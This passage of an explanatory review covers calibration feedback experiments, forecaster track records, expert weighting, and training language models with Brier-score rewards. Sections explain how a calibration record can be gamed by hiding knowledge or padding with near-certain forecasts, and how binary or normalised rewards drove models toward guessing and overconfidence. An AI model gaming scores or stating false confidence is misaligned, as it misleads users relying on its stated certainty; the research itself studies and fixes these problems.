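With two possible answers, the rule is the log score, rescaled and with a constant added, so it remains proper. Greenberg hoped people would learn faster from points they could understand within seconds, as dogs do when rewarded promptly, but he presents this as speculation and did not test it.

*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants were shown pairs of large urban areas, picked the one with more people in each pair and stated their confidence. A control group received no feedback training. An outcome-feedback group learned after each question whether they were right, and after each block of questions what percentage they had got right. A performance-feedback group received the same feedback plus their Practical score on every question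 and, after each block, a statement of how over- or underconfident they had been.

Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. This is the most direct evidence on whether people learn calibration from a proper score, because the two feedback groups differed only in whether they received scores and a report on their confidence. With so many participants, the experiments would probably have detected a large effect, but they could have missed a small one. People who scored higher on a measure of actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's views, were better calibrated but did not improve more than others from block to block.

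The points may be part of the problem, because they depend far more on luck than on calibration. Someone who says 80% and is right 70% of the time earns 0.8 points per question on average. Saying 70% would earn them 1.2, so correcting the error adds only 0.4 points per question. Each answer at 80% gains 6.9 points if it is right and loses 13.4 if it is wrong, so a user would need to average over hundreds of questions to notice the improvement. The report after each block should have been easier to learn from, but it didn't help either.

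A smaller study had a better result. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice describe a college football tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of their training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy. The researchers call the study exploratory, and its evidence is weaker in that matching students on recorded characteristics can't rule out the effects of unrecorded differences. But it tested forecasts of future events, while Martin and Mandel tested knowledge of city sizes.

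### What people learn from outcomes alone

Outcome feedback helped in the experiments by Niu and Harvey. For each of twenty unnamed countries, participants saw ten years of inflation figures, forecast the next year's figure, and stated the chance that their forecast would fall within 20% of the true value. In the first experiment, which used data from 87 people, one group saw the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts and the other never did. Neither group received feedback on the last ten.

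Participants were overconfident. They typically gave their forecasts about a 50% chance or better of being within 20% of the true value, but only about a quarter were. Feedback reduced this overconfidence.

| | Overconfidence, first ten countries | Overconfidence, last ten countries |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the first ten | 24 points | 24 points |
| No feedback | 29 points | 38 points |

The difference between the groups grew because the group without feedback became more confident with practice but no more accurate, not because the group with feedback became less overconfident. The benefit lasted after the feedback stopped. Niu and Harvey take this as a sign of learning, since people who had merely tried harder because they expected to see their results would have lost the benefit at that point.

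In a second experiment, Niu and Harvey analysed 388 people and varied how often they received feedback. People who received it twice did as well as those who received it ten times. The reduction in overconfidence was smaller, at 4 or 5 percentage points, and was clear only when all the feedback groups were pooled. Some participants also received a summary of their average error, such as how far they had overestimated inflation. They were about 5 points more overconfident than those who saw only the raw outcomes, perhaps because the more informative feedback led them to think they had improved more than they had.

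Feedback lowered people's confidence by about the same amount for easy countries and hard ones, so they learned how often they were right overall, but not when they were more likely to be right. It also made their inflation forecasts less biased, but in the first experiment it made them more erratic, and the average error was 0.88 percentage points with or without feedback. The stated confidence of the group with feedback had a Brier score of 0.29, against 0.35 for the group without. Both are worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

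Earlier studies that Niu and Harvey review suggest that people learn from outcomes mainly when the questions resemble one another. In an experiment by Winman and Juslin (1993), people judged which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. They were overconfident at first, but with feedback the bias disappeared by the fourth block of questions. Keren (1988) found no such effect with unrelated general-knowledge questions. Someone who learns that they overrated their knowledge of Swedish mortality can apply the lesson to the next question about it, but perhaps not to a question on an unrelated subject.

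Martin and Mandel's results don't fit this pattern, because all their questions were about city populations and feedback still didn't help. This may be because their participants had less to correct. On a question with two answers, even a guesser is right half the time, so stated confidence can't exceed accuracy by as much as it did in the inflation task. The intelligence analysts Kelly and Mandel tested were underconfident on similar questions about city populations before any training. The earlier studies also include exceptions to the pattern. Subbotin (1996) asked people to compare the sizes of European capitals or countries, and feedback reduced their underconfidence on easy pairs without affecting their overconfidence on hard ones.

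### Lower confidence or better judgment?

If training lowers everyone's confidence, overconfident people will appear to have become better judges, even though they may only have learned to report lower confidence. Researchers can test for this by including some questions on which people start out underconfident.

Kelly and Mandel studied 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial calibration course. The course lasts three to four hours and combines instruction with repeated tests, outcome feedback and performance feedback. Participants are also taught to start with very wide ranges and to imagine reasons why their answer might be wrong. Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger. They also gave 20 ranges, each of which they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

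The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course and became better calibrated after it. On the true-or-false questions, they started out underconfident and became more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence without making analysts better at judging when they were right. The study had no control group, so part of the change could have come from taking the test twice. But it isn't obvious why practice alone would lower confidence on both tasks, as the course's advice would.

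This kind of training may still help overconfident forecasters, since they need to lower their numbers. But giving everyone the same course is risky if an organisation can't tell in advance who is overconfident. Performance feedback should have an advantage because it can show underconfident forecasters that they need to raise their numbers. In Kelly and Mandel's study, the analysts received such feedback several times, along with advice that warned mostly about overconfidence, and the advice seems to have influenced them more.

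### The Good Judgment Project's experiments

The Good Judgment Project ran the largest experiments on real forecasts. It was one of five research groups in a tournament sponsored by the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. The questions included whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a given date. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team.

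Before making any forecasts, people took about an hour of online training. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where these fit, and watch for common biases such as overconfidence. Besides this instruction, it included a short test with feedback on their confidence. Teams had about 15 members, who never met. They shared information on a website and criticised one another's reasoning, but each member made a separate forecast.

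Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training and teamwork each improved accuracy in the first two years. They found that grouping the most accurate forecasters together also helped, though that depends on whether the same people stay accurate. Chang and colleagues (2016) followed the effect of training over four years. In the first year, 119 people trained in probability had Brier scores 10% better than 152 people without training. The advantage was 12% in the second year and 6% in the third, and training also helped in the fourth.

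It's less clear why the training helped. In the first year, another 113 people learned a different method, in which they questioned assumptions, looked for the main causes of an event and imagined best and worst cases. Their scores were 11% better than those of the untrained group, so they did at least as well as the people who had studied probability. Both courses may have taught something useful, or any serious hour of preparation may make people take more care. The second explanation remains possible because the untrained group had no substitute lesson.

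Moore and colleagues studied confidence in three years of the tournament, using 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. They compared the probabilities forecasters gave to the outcomes they considered most likely with how often those outcomes happened.

| | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
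| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

The last column doesn't always match the difference between the other two because of rounding. Overall, forecasters were overconfident by 2 to 3 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and by about 1 point with both training and teamwork. Among people working alone, training cut overconfidence by more than half, mostly by lowering their confidence but also by improving their accuracy. Teamwork mainly improved accuracy, and without training its effect on overconfidence was too small to distinguish from chance.

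These are good results for an hour's work, and they lasted the whole forecasting year, unlike the benefits in earlier laboratory studies. Moore and colleagues suggest that regular feedback may have helped to preserve them. But everyone in the experiment received that feedback. Once ten questions had closed, all the forecasters could see their average Brier score, which the project updated whenever another question closed, and leaderboards ranked them by it. The table compares trained people with untrained people and teams with individuals, but it includes no unscored group, so it can't show how much scoring contributed.

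Comparisons with other studies suggest a benefit but can't show how large it is. The tournament's individual forecasters without training were 4 points overconfident, while a review that Moore and colleagues cite found an average of 9 points, mostly in laboratory studies. Philip Tetlock's earlier long-term study of political experts, who received no timely feedback, found 12 points. But the groups also differed in other ways. The tournament's volunteers were unusually well educated and keen, and most spent several hours a week on their forecasts. They had to give a probability for every possible outcome, which is known to reduce overconfidence by itself. The type of question also seems to matter a lot, since Tetlock's experts were only about 3 points overconfident on short-term questions outside their own field.

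The tournament's forecasters also compared well with the weather forecasters on Brier scores. They scored 0.14 in a question's final week and 0.10 on its final day, while the weather forecasters scored 0.13. Moore and colleagues treat this as a sign of impressive calibration, but the calibration charts are better evidence, because a Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone and many questions become easy just before they close.

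People in their second or third year of the tournament were about as well calibrated as people in their first, though they should have been better calibrated if being scored taught calibration. Moore and colleagues mention some improvement between the start and end of a tournament year, but elsewhere in the paper they say that calibration was good from the outset and that they found no evidence it improved with experience within a year. Scoring clearly didn't stop people from being too certain. In 7.8% of forecasts, people gave an outcome a 100% chance, and these outcomes happened only 84% of the time, less often than outcomes given a 95% chance, which happened 90% of the time. Some of these forecasts may have been gambles for a high place on the leaderboard, especially those made soon after a question opened, which were the least accurate.

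Scoring may have helped even though forecasts didn't improve over the years. People who are only 4 points overconfident have little left to correct, and the largest gains in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study came almost at once. Merely knowing they will be scored could also make people careful from their first forecast. That extra effort could be valuable, but it might disappear when the scoring stops.

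### When scores could teach, and the missing comparison

People seem most likely to learn when they begin with a large, consistent error and answer many similar questions whose outcomes arrive soon. The inflation experiments met these conditions, as did Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's sessions, except that their questions were varied. Seeing a summary of many forecasts and discussing it with someone probably helps, though no experiment here has tested the effect of discussion separately. A person who makes a dozen varied forecasts a year and waits months for the answers has much less to learn from. With 12 forecasts, luck typically moves the share that come true by about 13 percentage points, which would hide most overconfidence.

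Even under good conditions, people who are scored usually learn to be less confident across the board. Discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't, has improved through instruction in the subject and, in the Good Judgment Project, through working with others who could supply information. A Brier score can show people that they need such instruction or information, but it can't replace them.

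The missing experiment would randomly assign people to two groups, ask both the same real forecasting questions for at least a year, and show both the outcomes, but show only one group its scores and calibration charts. Benson and Önkal came close with football forecasts, but their study lasted only four weeks. Martin and Mandel had the right groups but asked about city sizes, not future events. Adding a third group that is told someone is keeping score, but never sees its scores, would separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the information. Hiding the scores for a final period would show whether any improvement came from learning or only from effort.

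A large tournament would have enough forecasters to run this experiment. In Moore and colleagues' data, training reduced overconfidence by 2.3 points among people working alone, and individuals differed by 9 or 10 points. An experiment would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the Good Judgment Project had more than ten times that many forecasters.

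## How much does a good track record say about the next forecast?

Readers can use past scores to decide whom to trust, even if scoring teaches forecasters little. This works only if skill lasts from one set of questions to the next and the record is long enough to distinguish skill from luck.

### Does skill persist?

The best-known evidence comes from superforecasters, the top 2% in each year of the Good Judgment Project. People picked for an exceptional result usually do worse next time because part of it was luck, an effect called regression to the mean. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, report that superforecasters avoided this two years in a row, staying highly accurate across hundreds of questions on many topics. However, Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from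 the Good Judgment Project*, reports some regression, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. He draws partly on a book by Philip Tetlock, who ran the project with Mellers. Among all the forecasters, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

Those two figures are hard to explain by lasting skill alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would put only about 27% of one year's top 2% in the top 2% again. The most likely reason for the difference is that the project placed superforecasters together in elite teams. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of these teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The project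 could have measured how much the teams added by leaving some of the top 2%, chosen at random, to carry on as before.

Other estimates of persistence vary widely. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects several from the Good Judgment Project and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later tournament with the same government sponsor.

| Forecasters | Records compared | Correlation |
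|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, 515 people | Two random halves of the questions | 0.75 |
| Good Judgment Project, ranked by Brier score | Successive seasons | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Good Judgment Project, ranked by prediction-market earnings | Successive seasons | 0.25 and 0.18 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 326 volunteers | First 94 questions and next 94 | 0.36 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 547 paid online workers | Two sets of questions | 0.54 |

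The random split probably overstates how well a record predicts the future. Both halves cover the same period, so someone who had plenty of free time then, or whose view of the world happened to suit events, would do well on both. Comparing scores on earlier and later questions is more relevant to the next forecast. A correlation of 0.4 means that if a forecaster finishes one standard deviation above average this season, the best guess for next season is only 0.4 standard deviations above average.

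Short records lower these correlations. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied 326 volunteers in detail, and they answered only 14 questions each on average. By a standard formula for test length, records four times as long would raise the correlation from 0.36 to about 0.69 if each person's skill stayed the same.

Past accuracy is still a better guide than the usual substitutes. Before the tournament, Himmelstein and colleagues tested volunteers' reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The results helped predict accuracy at first, but past performance became the stronger predictor as questions closed. In the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, scores on tests of numerical reasoning correlated with accuracy at between 0.09 and 0.34. One study found a correlation of 0.15 between accuracy and the h-index, a measure of how many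 widely cited papers a researcher has written, and another found none.

A good record in one subject also partly carries over to others. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts found a correlation of 0.39 between calibration inside and outside an expert's specialty, and 0.31 for discrimination. It is harder to tell whether accuracy over months supports someone's views about AI in twenty years. A label such as "top forecaster" may not mean much without the record behind it. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* mentions a tournament, CSET Foretell, in which a team with that label finished well behind another team, though this was a single contest.

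### How many questions does it take?

Suppose a forecaster has given 90% to 20 independent events. If 90% is exactly right for each, the share that happen will usually fall within about 13 percentage points of 90%, since 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/20) is 0.13. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 13% chance of seeing 16 or fewer happen, which would look like overconfidence of at least ten points. A forecaster whose 90% events happen only 80% of the time has a 21% chance of seeing 18 or more happen, which would look like no overconfidence. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 140 forecasts at 90%.

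Comparing two forecasters takes even more questions. Suppose their true average Brier scores differ by 0.02, and that the gap between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. The number of independent questions needed to tell them apart is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15/0.02)² ≈ 440

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the true difference were 0.04, about 110 questions would be enough.

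Choosing between two forecasters takes much less evidence than showing a statistically significant difference between them. If one really is better by 0.02, that forecaster will be ahead after 40 questions about 80% of the time, so a record is worth considering even if it falls short of significance.

Choosing the leader of a large group is riskier, because the leader is likely to be lucky as well as good. Suppose 100 people have the same skill and their scores vary as in the example above. After 40 questions, the luckiest will typically score about 0.04 better than average, twice the real difference between the two forecasters in that example. A winner's score is therefore weaker evidence of skill when there are many contestants and few questions.

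All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Often they aren't. Someone who was gloomy about the world economy before 2020 could have correctly predicted recessions in forty countries that year and been right, in effect, about one thing. If every pair of outcomes among n questions has a correlation of ρ, the number of independent questions that would give the same information about calibration is roughly

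n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Forty questions with a correlation of 0.3 give about as much information as three independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, since a thousand would be equivalent to only 3.3. When comparing two forecasters, the correlation that matters is between the differences in their scores on each question. It will be high if they disagree about one thing that affects many questions, such as whether a war will spread.

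### Weighting experts by their scores

Experts on volcanoes or bridge failures can't build a track record by waiting for hundreds of questions to resolve. In Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in 1991, the organiser instead tests them on questions from their own field with answers the organiser already knows, then uses their scores to weight their answers to the questions of interest.

For each test question, an expert gives three numbers: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible values into four parts, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The organiser counts how many answers fell into each part and measures the mismatch as

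I = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

where pₖ is the expected share for part k and sₖ is the share observed. With N test questions, 2N × I roughly follows a known statistical distribution (chi-square with three degrees of freedom) if the expert is perfectly calibrated. The organiser uses this to work out the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least as large a mismatch by luck. That probability is the expert's score for statistical accuracy.

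A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges. It compares the expert's stated distribution with an even spread over a range wide enough to cover everyone's answers. Halving the width of every range an expert gives raises this score by about 0.6.

Each expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times information, and experts below a cut-off for statistical accuracy get no weight. The organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the weighted combination the best score on the test questions. The table shows how three experts might fare on 20 test questions before any cut-off.

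| | Answers in each of the four parts | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert X | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 86% |
| Expert Y | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Expert Z | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.02% |

Statistical accuracy affects an expert's influence much more than the narrowness of their ranges does. Expert Z gives the narrowest ranges but has almost no influence, because those ranges contain the answer only half the time when they should contain it 90% of the time. The method therefore often relies on one or two experts.

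Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies that had used the model. On the questions used to set the weights, the weighted combination of experts beat a simple average in all but one study, but this is an in-sample test. They then set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored both combinations on the rest, which is a fairer test. The weighted combination won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

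But Colson and Cooke scored the combinations by statistical accuracy times information, the same product that sets the weights. The simple average was more statistically accurate out-of-sample, but the weighted combination won because it was about twice as informative. Someone who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth as often as stated might reasonably prefer the simple average.

Robert Clemen had obtained a less favourable result in 2008. He left out one question at a time, set the weights using the others, and found that the weighted combination won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke objected that this method is biased against weighting. If an expert did badly on a question, leaving it out raises that expert's weight in the combination that is then tested on it. The objection is sound, and Colson and Cooke's larger test sets reduce the problem, but both tests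 used questions with known answers, not the ones the organisers wanted the experts to judge.

The weights also depend a lot on luck. A perfectly calibrated expert's statistical accuracy score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, depending only on luck. Two equally good experts could score 0.9 and 0.2, which would give the first more than four times the second's weight.

The test questions also have to resemble the real ones. Himmelstein and colleagues adapted Cooke's idea by giving forecasters a 50-question political quiz and measuring their overconfidence. Overconfidence on the quiz correlated at only about 0.15 with later forecasting errors, a much weaker link than the one between earlier and later forecasts. True-or-false questions about current affairs may be a poor substitute for the specialist questions that Cooke recommends, and the quiz wasn't very reliable.

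Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, compared performance across 6,761 expert forecasts with known answers. Combinations based on a score that generalises squared error to whole distributions were competitive with Cooke's classical model, so the case for weighting experts by past performance doesn't depend on his formula.

A good individual record doesn't always justify giving a forecaster a large weight, either. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe twenty equally skilled forecasters, nineteen of whom give the same forecast while one disagrees. The nineteen may all be relying on the same information, so removing one of them barely reduces the group's accuracy, while the twentieth may know something the others don't. Budescu and Chen proposed scoring people by how much the group's accuracy falls when their forecasts are left out, which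 gives the twentieth forecaster credit for that knowledge.

### Easy questions and adjusted scores

Nane and Cooke also found that performance varied more between questions than between experts. A forecaster may therefore improve their track record more by choosing easy questions, such as those about events that almost never happen, than by forecasting better.

The usual reply is to compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. The standardised Brier score that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe is

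(own score − average score on the question) ÷ standard deviation of scores on the question

A forecaster who scores 0.01 on a question where everyone scores about 0.01 gains nothing. One who scores 0.20 on a question where the average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.10 gets a standardized score of −1, which is good because lower scores are better.

Researchers can use this score to study skill, but organisers shouldn't award prizes by it, because dividing by the standard deviation makes it improper. Suppose half of a large crowd says 80% and half says 90%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.015. If it doesn't, their scores are 0.64 and 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.085. Dividing by the larger number shrinks the penalty for a confident error, so someone who believes 80% gets the best expected score by reporting about 96%.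 Subtracting the other forecasters' average without dividing, as in the prize lottery that Witkowski and colleagues proposed, avoids this problem.

Himmelstein and colleagues found that average accuracy improved steadily over the last twelve weeks before a question closed, so people who wait have an easier task. They tried two statistical models that allow for both timing and the difficulty of each question. One, item response theory, comes from educational testing and gives more weight to questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones. The gain over simple standardising was small, with correlations between scores on the first 94 questions and the next 94 of 0.36 for simple standardising, 0.36 for item response theory and 0.40 for the other model.

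No adjustment can show how someone would have done on the questions they skipped. A tournament can require everyone to answer the same set, but some people will then answer carelessly. Skipping can also be a sign of skill. In a study by Bennett and Steyvers, people who skipped questions with no correct answer tended to be more accurate on the others.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

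Calibration is easier to manipulate than a proper score. Seidenfeld argues in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* that a calibration score is improper over a limited number of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that one event has a 60% chance and an unrelated one has a 40% chance. If they report those probabilities, each forecast forms its own group, the observed frequency in each group can only be 0% or 100%, and the expected calibration error is 0.24. If they report 50% for both, the forecasts share a group. There is a 52% chance that exactly one event happens, which looks like perfect calibration, and the expected error falls to 0.12. Hiding what they know therefore improves their expected calibration, but it worsens their expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.25.

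A forecaster can also repair a bad calibration record. If only five of the ten events they gave a 70% chance have happened, they can say 70% for the next five events that seem certain. If all five happen, the share rises to 10 out of 15, or 67%, and the calibration chart looks almost perfect.

Even a long record may not solve the problem. Dawid proves in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that any coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated in the long run. A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability and they update them as outcomes arrive. An expert and a novice can both expect good calibration, so Seidenfeld concludes that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another.

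A forecaster who expects to be well calibrated may be wrong. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever happens.

No fixed method can guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever happens. An opponent who controls the weather and can work out each day's forecast in advance could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecasts would always be badly wrong. The forecaster can counter this by choosing each forecast partly at random, so that the opponent may know the odds but not the result of the draw.

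Sergiu Hart's version of the proof treats this as a game. If the opponent has to reveal their plan first, the forecaster knows each day's chance of rain and can announce it, rounded to the nearest allowed value. Over a long run, those forecasts will be close to perfectly calibrated. Under the minimax theorem, a player who may randomise does as well by choosing a strategy first as by choosing it second, in any finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss. So the forecaster must have a way of randomising forecasts that works against every plan, without knowing which one the opponent is following.

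Hart's argument proves that a method exists but doesn't show what it is. One such method keeps a tally for each forecast it can make, say every multiple of 10%. Suppose the days given 40% have included three more rainy days than they should have, and the days given 50% have included one fewer. If it rains today, a forecast of 40% would make the record worse and a forecast of 50% would make it better. If it stays dry, the opposite is true. If the forecaster chooses at random, giving 40% one time in four and 50% three times in four, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whether or not it rains.

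If some value has a perfect record or no record yet, the forecaster can use that one. Otherwise, they can always find two neighbouring values where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. Rain can't be rarer than stated on days given 0%, or more common than stated on days given 100%, so the forecasts must switch from too low to too high somewhere in between. The error left after the cancelling comes from the gap between the two values. A finer scale makes that error smaller but takes longer to work.

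Few people would go to this trouble, and the method needs far more forecasts than most people ever make. But it shows that calibration alone doesn't prove knowledge. The method can't produce discrimination. If it rains at random on 30% of days, the method's Brier score will settle near 0.21, the same as Forecaster A's in the first example, and anyone who can pick out the wet days will beat that score.

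### Getting calibration without losing expertise

If anyone can be calibrated, a forecaster's value lies in how they sort events into more and less likely ones. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) turn this idea into a method for improving on an existing forecaster. Forecaster B in the first example had a Brier score of 0.145. If each forecast had matched the frequency that followed, the score would have been 0.141, which Foster and Hart call the refinement score. To "calibeat" B means scoring 0.141 or lower in the long run, without knowing the frequencies in advance.

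A simple way to do this is to hear B's forecast each morning and announce how often it has rained so far on days when B gave the same forecast. If it rained on seven of the ten days that B put at 80%, the new forecast is 70%. Each forecast uses only past outcomes, so the correction isn't tested on the days that produced it. Early forecasts will be poor because they depend on a handful of days, but their effect on the average score disappears as the record grows. The result holds for any sequence of weather, and the method requires no knowledge of meteorology.

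*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines whether these guarantees still hold when the scoring rule changes. A forecaster whose calibration error is close to zero under the Brier score also has a calibration error close to zero under every other proper score with limited penalties (so not the log score). The calibeating guarantee may not hold, because which forecaster sorts better can depend on the rule.

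A forecaster with a better Brier score can still be a worse guide to a particular decision. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster says 20% on half the days and 80% on the rest. A second says 0% on a fifth of days, 100% on another fifth and 50% on the remaining three-fifths. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, and so calibeats the first. Now suppose a farmer must decide each day whether to cover a crop, and loses the same amount from either kind of mistake. The farmer will be wrong on 20% of days with the first forecaster and 30% with the second. The farmer's losses are also a proper score, though not a strictly proper one, so the second forecaster does better than the first on one proper score and worse on another.

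The remedy is to sort days by both sets of forecasts and match the frequency of rain within each combination, such as the days when the first forecaster said 80% and the second said 50%. Foster and Hart prove that someone who does this will, in the long run, serve every user whose gains and losses are limited at least as well as the first forecaster did. The simpler running-average method has a weaker guarantee, which covers only scores that change gradually with the forecast. It doesn't cover the farmer's losses, which jump when the forecast passes 50%.

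The same approach can be used with several forecasters, but the number of possible combinations of forecasts grows quickly. If three forecasters each use the eleven multiples of 10% from 0% to 100%, there are 1,331 possible combinations, and most would never occur in a tournament with a few hundred questions.

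## What happens when the forecaster being scored is a machine?

Experiments on language models can test more cleanly than human studies whether forecasters learn from being scored. Researchers can train copies of one model on the same questions with different scoring rules, then compare the copies with the original model on new questions. The copies also get far more feedback than a person could, because training can cover thousands of questions with several attempts at each.

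The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts with high rewards more likely. In forecasting, the model reads a question and some news, writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. Once the outcome is known, the reward is the negative of the forecast's Brier score, so better forecasts get higher rewards.

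### Why rewarding right answers encourages overconfidence

Most reasoning models learn from a simpler reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets the same reward as an error. The model is therefore not penalized for guessing or for claiming to be certain.

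Their alternative asks the model for an answer and a confidence, q, that the answer is right. With c as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

If a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, minus a Brier penalty on its stated confidence, it gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. It avoids the penalty but earns 0. If an answer has a chance r of being right, the best confidence to state is r, and the expected reward is then r − r(1 − r) = r², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If the log score replaces the Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than an honest one. An honest 50% answer would earn an expected 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

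Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, on a scale from 0 to 1. Discrimination is the probability that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

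| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Calibration error on other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Right answers plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The fall from 0.37 to 0.03 partly reflects practice, because the model in the second row never had to state a confidence during training. The third row is a fairer comparison and shows a smaller advantage. On unfamiliar question sets, even the best method left an average gap of 21 percentage points. The questions also had settled answers, so they weren't forecasts.

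### Training on real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the Brier reward to train a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. They gave the model news headlines from before each forecast date. They trained it on each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led it to memorise outcomes.

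Rewarding the model with a proper scoring rule did not prevent overconfidence at first. With a standard training algorithm, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the division, which they say shrinks the rare but large penalties for confident errors.

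For example, suppose four attempts produce forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for a kind of event that happens 70% of the time. The table shows the average signal each forecast receives. A higher signal makes that forecast more likely in future.

| Forecast | Average subtracted | Average subtracted, then divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | +0.015 | −0.03 |
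| 80% | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | −0.025 | +0.38 |

The division makes 90% the best forecast, for the same reason it makes the standardised Brier score improper. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, only 7.9% of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges. The model then began to produce gibberish and switch between English and Chinese, so they added penalties for nonsense.

They tested the final version on 1,265 later questions.

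| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The final version also used 100,000 machine-written questions and combined seven forecasts per question, so not all of this improvement came from learning on real outcomes. Training on the 10,000 market questions alone gave 0.199.

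Two papers from 2026 repeated the gain with larger models. In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), training improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a 120-billion-parameter model on 7,076 news questions, using five proper scoring rules. On 965 new questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186, against 0.204 for always stating the base rate. The copy trained on the Brier score reached 0.165, and its calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057. The copy trained on the log score had the lowest calibration error, 0.043. Calibration error fell only to 0.095 in the copy whose rule put most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. Most rules had only one training run, so small differences between them may be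 due to chance.

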